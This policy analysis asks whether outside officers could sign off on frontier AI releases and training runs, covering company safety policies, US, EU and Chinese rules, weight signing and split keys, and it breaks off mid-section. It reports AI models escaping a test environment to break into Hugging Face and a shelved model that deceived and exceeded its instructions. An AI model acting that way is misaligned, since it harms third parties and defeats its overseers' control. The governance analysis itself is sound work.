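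These powers differ in what happens when nobody acts. A release that needs approval can't go ahead without it, just as an Italian presidential decree is invalid until a minister countersigns. If an official can only block a release, it goes ahead unless the official steps in, much as a decree can take effect when the Court of Auditors misses its deadline. The EU's rules and the main American proposal both rely on an official acting in time.

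### Two executives at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, makes its release decisions under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risks. The latest version took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

The main document under the policy is the Risk Report, in which the company assesses how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. Anthropic's own experts draft it and other staff look for weak points. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with development or release. The board of directors learns of the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that chooses some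 of its directors.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so most releases do not have their own. It promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed publicly.

Anthropic may argue that a model adds little danger because rival models already pose similar risks. If that argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report as well as the two executives. Requiring extra signatures here is sensible because every company in a race can make the same argument about the others. But the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, so one of the two executives whose power the rule limits would normally judge whether the argument's role is "major".

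Outside reviewers can criticise a Risk Report but cannot stop a release. Anthropic must bring in at least one reviewer when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the report. A model is highly capable if it could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has helped to double the pace of AI progress. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), the Trust has also been able to request a review since April 2026, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

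The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see an almost complete report and can publish their disagreements. They receive it within a week of when the board and the Trust do, and by then the two executives have already approved it. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days, so a damning review could arrive after the release. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

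The Responsible Scaling Officer resembles a Qualified Person, the expert who certifies batches of medicine, because in both cases an employee may have to approve the employer's product. But a drug company cannot legally sell an uncertified batch. Anthropic's board, by contrast, can change the company's policy after consulting the Trust. The policy also has no rule for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive.

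Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Anthropic dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It argued that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

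The argument is somewhat persuasive for a company acting alone, but accepting it removes the only commitment to refuse that would have bound Anthropic in advance. The company still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and it can pause at any time. It also says the best solution is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers, which is close to asking for an outside signatory.

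### Google's internal councils

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a similar policy called the Frontier Safety Framework. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm if it had no safeguards. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reaches one of these levels needs a safety case, a written argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, before an external launch. The February 2025 version let Google make such a model generally available only once an internal governance body had found the case adequate, and it named several candidates, including an AGI Safety Council. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence.)

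Several people therefore have to agree before Google releases its most dangerous models, but they all work at Google. Under the framework, Google expects to share information with governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public, but is not required to get their permission before releasing it.

### The joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Microsoft, its largest backer, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve their most capable models before either company deployed them. On paper this was close to a countersignature, because OpenAI at the time needed the agreement of people from another company.

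In practice the companies seem to have bypassed the joint board. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first disputed the report, then confirmed it. In 2025, Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey wrote that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the company's directors that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one.

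The software worked just as well without approval, and no customer or regulator expected a certificate. Microsoft was also an odd choice of second signatory because it wanted to sell the same models. A brief news search found no recent mention of the board, so it is unclear whether it still exists.

### The committee above OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards for each frontier model and the company's leadership accepts or rejects them. The Safety and Security Committee, made up of board members, oversees those decisions. OpenAI (2025) said in February of that year that the committee could delay a release until the company had resolved its safety concerns.

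The committee's power gained outside backing in October 2025. OpenAI was turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, under the control of its nonprofit parent. State attorneys general supervise charities, so California and Delaware could have challenged the plan. In return for not objecting, California obtained a set of undertakings, recorded in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

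- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
- On safety and security, committee members and the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings and receives its papers.
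- OpenAI must tell the attorney general before it makes material changes to the committee's authority.

Delaware similarly required that at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, be off the company's board within a year, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, the state's attorney general, told Delaware Public Media (2025) that her office would monitor OpenAI every quarter and that she was prepared to sue.

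Neither attorney general approves releases. If OpenAI ignored its committee, California could take the dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, and a judge might order the company to keep its commitments. The committee has legal support that James Comey lacked when he refused to certify the surveillance programme in 2004. But a lawsuit takes time, and an open release would make the weights impossible to recall within hours.

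The committee has used its power, whereas the Guardasigilli is not known to have refused a visa. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other releases. He said he had met no resistance. The testimony appears in a September report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring. The coalition welcomed the testimony but noted that OpenAI had not explained when or why the delays took place.

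The coalition's other findings are less encouraging. The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that they have their own staff for this work. OpenAI has not published the contract that defines their approval right, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions count as "safety and security". By October, only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors did not also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page. They were Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the nonprofit appointed on 9 September.

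The overlap between the charity's and the company's boards is a serious weakness. A director who sits on both must disregard the company's finances when deciding a safety question, then consider them again for the next item on the agenda. The undertakings require annual training on this, which is better than nothing. Kolter has less of a conflict because he has no seat on the company's board, but as chair he can't do the work of an inspectorate alone.

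### OpenAI's pause and its shelved model

OpenAI twice held back its own work in 2026 after a serious failure. On 21 July it disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that about 700 AI agents took part, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. OpenAI did not realise that its models were responsible until Hugging Face had made the attack public.

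People at OpenAI had earlier chances to stop it. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". After the agents crashed a server on 4 July, the company repaired it and resumed testing three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about these warnings. Even with a good contract, a committee cannot refuse anything in time if it learns of the problem from the news.

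In early August OpenAI also found signs that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability. It delayed the release and voluntarily told the White House. Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models for this reason.

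OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it tested smaller ones. It also tightened the isolation of its test environments and extended automatic monitoring, which uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. Staff are supposed to stop an activity if the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot rule it out within 30 minutes.

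After the short hold, OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

A few weeks later OpenAI cancelled a release altogether. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company had found high levels of deception and that the model went beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI probably lost something by this decision, since it had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

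These cases show that a developer can quickly stop its own product. OpenAI's staff had the test results at once, whereas an outside officer would have had to learn of the problem from the staff.

But whoever imposes a limit voluntarily can usually lift it, as NASA's booster manager did with his launch constraint before the *Challenger* disaster. OpenAI did more in August, because it changed its systems before resuming, but it decided for itself when the changes were sufficient. Its Preparedness Framework had not changed since April 2025 and, as Not For Private Gain pointed out, had no safeguards ready for a model at the Critical level. The company was therefore writing the standard while deciding whether it had met it.

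Another company might have decided differently. That same month, Anthropic concluded that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies may have been right, since their models and safeguards differed. But each judged its own work, and nobody else had the authority to compare the two.

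Outside organisations have since gained better access at OpenAI. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI said that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure site inside the company. They may well find evidence that justifies refusing a release, but they could not block the release themselves.

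### What can American officials do?

The federal government has mostly asked developers for access and promises. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary access to models before their release but gave no agency the power to block a release. The government has not published the testing framework that followed in August, so outsiders cannot tell what officials test for or what they would do about a bad result.

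Informal pressure may still matter. Jesse White's missing signature delayed the seating of a new senator in 2009 even though it had no legal effect. Officials' doubts about a model could similarly delay its release if large customers or insurers asked about them. Customers would find that hard while the framework is secret, because they would not know whether a developer had taken part or how its model had performed.

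Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House on 29 September. It has four layers of control: an internal safety team, an external auditor, technical safeguards and a review by independent board members. The accord had no deadlines at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies agreed with the government's AI task force in early December.

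By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" for an independent board committee to meet by then to review compliance.

These pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and release a new model the next morning. The announced commitments concern monitoring and review, and none requires a company to wait for the auditor's approval before a release. The company also chooses the auditor, as a drug manufacturer chooses its Qualified Person. The accord could still be useful groundwork, because an officer with the power to refuse a release would need audited controls and agreed standards.

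California can punish a large developer for breaking its published safety promises, because the state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires such developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet this and similar European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the company's Preparedness Framework. For instance, it mainly covers models that outsiders use, and it omits the promise to stop further development at the Critical level.

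OpenAI replies in effect that the older framework remains the foundation and that some of its practices go beyond what the law requires. That description is fair, but it means that California's penalties apply to the narrower promises, and the risk of a penalty gives a company good reason to promise less.

A court could order a company to stop a release, and Florida has asked one to intervene over the development of new models. But courts act only when somebody sues, and judges do not examine every model before its release.

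### The Senate proposals

The strongest American proposal comes from Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises what Reuters learned from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person who knew about the talks. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. It would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court.

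By 14 September the senators had not published a text, and they were still discussing how much power the government should have. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. If developers ran all the tests, the government could refuse a release but would have little independent evidence to justify refusing.

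A refusal would be binding if it stayed in force until a judge had ruled on the developer's challenge. If the developer could release the model in the meantime, a later government victory would achieve little, at least for published weights. But a long case could keep a safe model off the market until it was out of date. Italy limits such delays by giving the Court of Auditors short deadlines, and American legislators could do the same for the judge.

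The draft would also override state AI laws, so California's transparency act could lose much of its force. OpenAI's commitments to California would probably survive because they rest on the state's power over charities, though the company's lawyers might argue otherwise.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has a separate bill that would give the government 45 days of access to new models. This would improve on voluntary access because officials could count on having time to examine the models, but access alone would not let them block a release. If developers had to wait out the 45 days, the bill would also impose a short delay. President Napolitano's refusal to sign the Englaro decree shows that a delay can sometimes be decisive, but most dangerous models would be just as dangerous six weeks later.

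Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026.

### Withdrawal in Europe and filing in China

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. It presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but it does not need permission to release the model.

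The Commission acts through its AI Office, which can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself. It may ask for access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 then allows the Commission to require a developer to reduce the risks, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Act calls these requests, but a developer that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers from 2 August 2026.

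This is a binding refusal by an independent authority, the only one in any Western jurisdiction that covers frontier models in general. Its main weakness is timing, because the Commission normally needs grounds for serious concern and may first open a dialogue with the developer. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice send the AI Office a safety report on a new model, but normally only have to do so by the time of release, so officials may not start reading it until the model is in public use.

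A late order can still work for a hosted release, but it would do very little about published weights. The order also applies only to the EU market, so a developer could keep offering the model elsewhere.

China checks some AI services earlier, before they open to the public. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, this filing works more like a licence than a ministerial duty to stamp a form. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and its local offices examine applications and can send them back, and providers wait for the result before launching. The regulator counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024.

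The officials have detailed rules to apply, as the Court of Auditors did with the Messina bridge. A technical standard issued in February 2024 requires providers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. People check the answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 of these, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer. The standard lists political risks first, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, followed by discrimination, commercial violations and others.

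A model could therefore pass while having dangerous abilities that the questions don't cover, or fail because it discusses politics too freely. The system does show that a government can make hundreds of AI services wait for approval without closing down the industry, which is evidence against the claim that prior approval is impractical. But checking a chatbot's answers is far easier than finding out whether a model can plan a cyberattack or deceive its testers.

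The Chinese measures also leave gaps. They exempt companies and institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover most internal deployment. They were written for services, and it is less clear how far they apply to a developer that only publishes weights for others to run.

### The four tests applied

The table treats the two Senate proposals as if Congress had passed them. "Lawful" in the last column means lawful in the place where the rule applies.

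| Who checks the release | May they refuse? | Does a refusal bind? | Do they see the evidence independently? | Is a release lawful without their approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, though the policy has no rule for a split with the chief executive | Only under a voluntary policy | Full access, but as an employee | Yes |
| Google's internal councils | Yes | Only under a voluntary policy | Good access, but from inside the company | Yes |
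| Microsoft and OpenAI's joint board, if it still exists | Yes, on paper | The companies reportedly bypassed it | Its members came from both companies | Yes, unless it broke a contract between the two companies |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes | Yes, by contract, and California can go to court | Mostly relies on the company | Not without breaking OpenAI's undertakings |
| US government testers | No | No | Only if the developer cooperates | Yes |
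| Auditors under the White House accord | The accord's published commitments give them no such power | No | Not yet known | Yes |
| US government under Warner's bill | No | No | Yes, for 45 days | Yes, perhaps after a wait |
| US government under the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Yes | Yes, unless a court overturns it | Still in dispute | Yes, unless the government blocks it |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes, within the EU | Yes, it can demand access and run tests | Yes, until the Commission acts |
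| Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes | Yes, for the public services it covers | Partly, since providers do much of the testing | No, for those services |

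## Could an outside officer's signature control the release of model weights?

An outside officer's signature could partly control the release of model weights. If the law punished unsigned releases, the officer's refusal could stop a law-abiding developer from publishing a model's weights and stop large cloud companies from running them for customers. But a refusal would not make the file unusable, so anyone who already had readable weights, through theft, a leak or an earlier release, could go on running them. The officer's decision would therefore matter most before an open release, which nobody can reverse.

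### A release procedure with two signatures

A workable procedure would have four steps:

1. The developer fixes the exact files it wants to release and computes a hash of each. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula produces from a file. The common SHA-256 formula gives 64 characters, and changing a single weight produces a completely different result. The developer lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it.
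2. The developer sends the officer the manifest, its test evidence and a copy of the model to run. The officer's staff recompute the hashes, to be sure they have the version the developer wants to release, and run tests of their own.
3. The officer signs the same manifest, or refuses and gives written reasons. An approval states which kind of release it covers and on what conditions.
4. Each host, meaning a company that distributes the files or runs the model for customers, recomputes the hashes and checks both signatures. If either signature is missing or does not match, the host may not serve the model.

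The hash prevents Lord Somers's mistake of sealing a document with blanks, because the approval does not cover a file that someone changes afterwards. The officer might rely partly on third-party evaluations, which RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, defines as assessments by an organisation separate from the developer. Test reports should name the hash too, because those evaluators may have seen an earlier version.

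Engineers have already built most of the tools. In June 2025 an industry group, the Open Source Security Foundation, published a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the publisher signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. One signature covers the whole manifest, which lists the model's files. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing does not alter the model.

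According to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, other parties can add their own signed statements, such as a test score. An officer's approval could be another such statement. The chip maker NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

The fourth step is the least developed. CoSAI advises hosts and users to check signatures, but each decides for itself whose signature to trust. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies load models onto their servers, reports that enforcement at this stage "remains manual". A law would have to require hosts to check signatures and specify which officer's key they must accept.

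### Locking the weights with a split key

A digital signature proves that the holder of a private key approved particular files. It does not hide or lock the files, so a computer can run the weights without checking the signature.

Nobody can read an encrypted file without the decryption key. If the developer and the officer each hold part of that key, the arrangement resembles seal custody. Cryptographers can divide a key among three holders so that any two can recover it but one alone learns nothing about it.

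Suppose the key is the number 7, though a real key is far longer. A computer picks a random number, here 3, and works out 7 + 3*x* for each holder, keeping only the remainder after division by 11.

| Holder | *x* | 7 + 3*x* | Share (remainder after division by 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Officer | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Third holder | 3 | 16 | 5 |

The developer and the officer can recover the key by doubling the first share and subtracting the second. This gives 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11. The method works because the random number cancels out, as in 2 × (7 + 3) − (7 + 6) = 7. The officer and the third holder can recover the key by calculating 3 × 2 − 2 × 5 = −4, then adding 11 to get 7. The developer's share of 10 is useless alone, because it fits every possible key from 0 to 10, each with a different random number.

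The officer's power depends on who the third holder is. The developer and the third holder can recover the key together, so if the third holder is the developer's own law firm, the developer can easily bypass the officer's refusal. If the third holder is an appeal body, the refusal stands unless that body overrides it. The officer and the third holder could also unlock the weights without the developer, much as Lord Eldon used the Great Seal without the king in 1811. Splitting the key between two holders who must both agree would avoid these problems, but if either lost their share, the encrypted copy could never be unlocked.

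A split key prevents use of the weights only if nobody already has a readable copy. The developer normally has one, because its computers produced the weights and it needs them to test the model. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Anyone with a forgotten readable copy could use the model without the key. When the holders combine their shares of the key, whoever runs the computer they use may also be able to save the key or the unlocked weights, unless the hardware prevents it.

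Split keys would be most useful when a developer sends a model to outside hosts. A cloud company could store the encrypted file but could not run the model until the officer supplied a share of the key. Split keys would do nothing after an open release, because the developer would have given everyone unencrypted weights.

### How developers guard weights now

At least one developer, Anthropic, already requires a second person's approval for access to its model weights. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who wants access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get that approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The files are very large, so a low enough limit would give security staff time to notice a theft.

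This approval controls who can reach the weights, while management still decides whether to release them. The security standard behind it also excluded "sophisticated" insiders from the threats it covered, and Anthropic defined that group to include anyone able to request temporary access. The standard was therefore not designed to stop the employees best placed to leak a model. A regulator could still adapt the idea by making an outside officer the second approver only for copying weights out of the company.

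Much current thinking on weight security goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute. In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues recommended keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. The report identified 38 ways to attack the weights and defined five levels of security, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs, while one at level 5 could plausibly stop the most capable states.

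Progress towards the upper levels has been slow. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn level 5 into detailed requirements, appeared only in May 2026. GovAI noted that Anthropic has dropped level 4 as a commitment of its own and now presents it as a recommendation for the whole industry. In May, Anthropic doubted that it could move its work onto isolated networks within one or two years. By October it had built trial versions and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

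Proof of which model a host is running would help an officer more directly. In a proposed internet standard from 2026, Sharif pointed out that existing signatures cover stored files and that no production system ties each output to a specific model version. Anthropic reported in October that it had built a prototype to check that outputs come from a particular set of weights. If outsiders could run a check like this, the officer could catch a host that stored the approved model but served another.

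The know-how behind a model is harder to guard than its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) found that this knowledge is scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and that some of it can leak in a brief conversation. A rival who learned it could train a similar model without copying the weights that an officer had refused to release.

### Open, hosted and internal use

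| Type of use | When the officer must decide | Can a later refusal undo it? | What would enforce a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Before publication | No | Penalties for the developer and checks by hosts |
| Hosted release | Before launch, with a chance to reconsider | Yes, for future use | The host can switch the model off |
| Internal deployment | Before staff start using the model for real work | Yes, if the officer finds out about it | Records and inspections |

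Even supporters of open release accept that it is irreversible. In an industry letter defending open weights, Microsoft (2026) conceded that developers lose control of the weights once they are released and that altered versions are hard to trace.

Open release also changes what the officer has to judge. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn that users can get round a model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on new examples. Anthropic similarly said in a footnote that a model might be unable to pass the company's tests for resistance to misuse if the weights were public. The officer should therefore assess an open release as if the safeguards were gone, and could rightly refuse it even after approving the same model for hosted release.

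A wrongful refusal is also easier to correct than a wrongful approval, because nobody can take back model weights once they are published. This is a good reason for caution, though delay has drawbacks. Microsoft argued that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. A tiered release, which Özcan and colleagues favour, would partly answer that objection. The officer could approve hosted access first and consider publication after some months of monitoring.

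The United States currently takes the opposite approach. Its voluntary federal review of new models reportedly exempts open-weight models made by US companies (Hess 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

Hosted models are much easier to withdraw than released weights. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5, its new public model, or the more capable Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The company announced the shutdown the same day. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts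 export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

The order worked quickly, but it was blunt. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the security concern. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the model's safeguards, which exposed minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. Written reasons would have given it a list of defects to fix, like the one the Court of Auditors gave the government over the Messina bridge.

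An officer could also approve a limited hosted release. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Even if a model is withdrawn, a rival may already have used its outputs to train another model, a practice called distillation. Tech Policy Press reported that some US officials had considered restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation from American ones.

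A company may deploy a model internally without ever releasing it. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed a model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company had no plans at the time to release it externally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted the company's admission that it was less confident about this model's risks than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

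A signature required only at release would not have brought Model 2 before an officer, yet models can harm outsiders before release. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. Legislators could require a signature before a developer's staff use a new model for anything beyond testing. Because the developer runs the model on computers it controls, no separate host would check for that signature. The officer would therefore need access to the company's records and a right to inspect. Legislators could also require a signature earlier, before training.

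### Why unsigned weights still run

Model weights run whether or not an officer has signed them, so hosts would have to enforce the signature requirement, as courts and the gazette do for Italian laws. They could enforce it only on people who need a host. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open models need specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device.

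If the officer refuses to sign, the developer still has a working model. It could use the model internally, and a disgruntled employee could publish the weights. Penalties might deter the company, but they would be less likely to deter an employee who expected to stay anonymous.

CoSAI recommends a new signature whenever someone alters a model. Under that rule, a developer that updated its hosted model every few weeks would soon create a queue for the officer. To shorten the queue, the rule could list the kinds of change that a developer may make without asking, such as compressing the weights by an approved method. The size of a change would be a poor basis for a fast track, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove safeguards.

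Some of the most important safeguards are outside the weights. A hosted model usually runs behind filters that block dangerous requests, and removing a filter doesn't change the weights' hash. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and used Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. For about two weeks they could access the model without filters that would have blocked biological requests. Nobody took the weights, and a hash check would not have detected the problem. An approval for hosted release should therefore cover the filters and settings as well as the weights.

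### Compressed and altered copies

People who run open models themselves often use quantised copies, whose weights have been rounded to save memory, usually by someone other than the original developer. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded collections of such files on Hugging Face. None included enough information about how its files were made for an outsider to reproduce them exactly from the original weights.

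A user cannot confirm that a compressed copy was made from the approved model and has not been tampered with. The person who made the copy can sign it, but the signature proves only who made it. Italy had a similar problem in 1947, when Giuseppe Grassi, the Keeper of the Seals, put his visa on the original Constitution but the public read a gazette with misprints.

This gap looks fixable. Liu and Tsai supplied the missing settings for four collections whose makers had disclosed more than most. They reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly on one common type of processor. They also found a software setting that produced identical files on all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Legislators could require anyone who distributes compressed copies of a frontier model to publish the compression settings. Hosts could then accept a copy once someone had reproduced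 it from the approved weights.

Fine-tuned versions are harder to handle because they are supposed to differ from the original, and a full review of each one would overwhelm any office. If the officer approved an open release expecting users to fine-tune the model, that approval could reasonably cover versions that needed little extra training. A developer that added a great deal of training would have to apply again.

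Thieves would ignore the procedure, but it could still limit what they did with a stolen model if hosts refused every large model that lacked both signatures. Even an altered copy would fail this check, whereas a thief could get around a list of banned hashes by changing one weight, which changes the hash. The law would need to exempt small models so that students and hobbyists would not have to seek approval for harmless experiments.

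### Open models from other countries

An officer's refusal to sign in one country does not bind developers in another. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures put the model within one generation of American frontier models. According to the Atlantic Council, the strongest open-weight models since 2025 have come from Chinese laboratories. President Xi Jinping publicly backed open-source AI in July.

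Refusing a release could protect only a short lead. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, as Hedlin reported. The Centre for Future Generations cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that open models lag by an average of about three months across general capabilities. If these estimates hold, an American officer who refused an open release might give defenders a few months to repair vulnerable software before a comparable foreign model appeared. That delay could be worthwhile, but it would not stop the ability from becoming available.

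Just Security published a stronger objection, that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would steer universities, start-ups and foreign governments towards Chinese models. This objection applies fully to a ban but less to case-by-case review, which most models would presumably pass. However, a slow or unpredictable office could have much the same effect as a ban.

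A fair rule would apply to every large model that local hosts serve, wherever its developer is based. The officer could test foreign open models without the developer's help, because anyone can download the weights. But if the officer refused to sign, users could still run the model at home or rent access from a host abroad.

Agreement between governments would close more of that gap. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that both the American and Chinese governments had signalled that they might restrict open-weight models. Their stated reasons had more to do with protecting their own technology than with safety reviews, so they may not agree on a common test.

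### Duties on hosts and penalties for developers

Some people who oppose controls on models themselves support rules for the companies that host them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues against export controls but says that the firms providing access to models are often best positioned to deal with misuse. Large hosts are few enough to inspect, have business to lose and already run automated checks on files. A host that served an unsigned frontier model could be fined, as a medicine wholesaler can be penalized for buying from an unlicensed supplier.

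Penalties would work best against developers with assets and customers in the country, including some foreign companies. Sharma describes the Chinese strategy as giving the weights away and selling the products around them, and a government could fine the companies selling those products or exclude the products from its market. It could do little to penalize an anonymous uploader. The penalty should apply to publication itself, because the weights would have spread by the time anyone proved harm.

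A developer in the United States might object to a signature requirement on the grounds that publishing weights is speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. The requirement would probably stand a better chance in court if the officer had to decide by a fixed date, using published criteria, and the developer could quickly appeal to a judge, than if the officer could delay indefinitely.

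## Could an outside officer's signature control a large training run?

An outside officer's signature could control a large training run more firmly than it could control a file of weights, but the officer would know less when signing, because there is no model to test when the run begins. A large run occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks, so inspectors can find it and the operator can switch it off. Several signatures during the run, each tied to test results, would give more control than a single one at the start. The compute thresholds now in law in the EU and California do not require any signature. A developer that crosses them must notify officials or publish information, and may go on training.

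### How long a run takes

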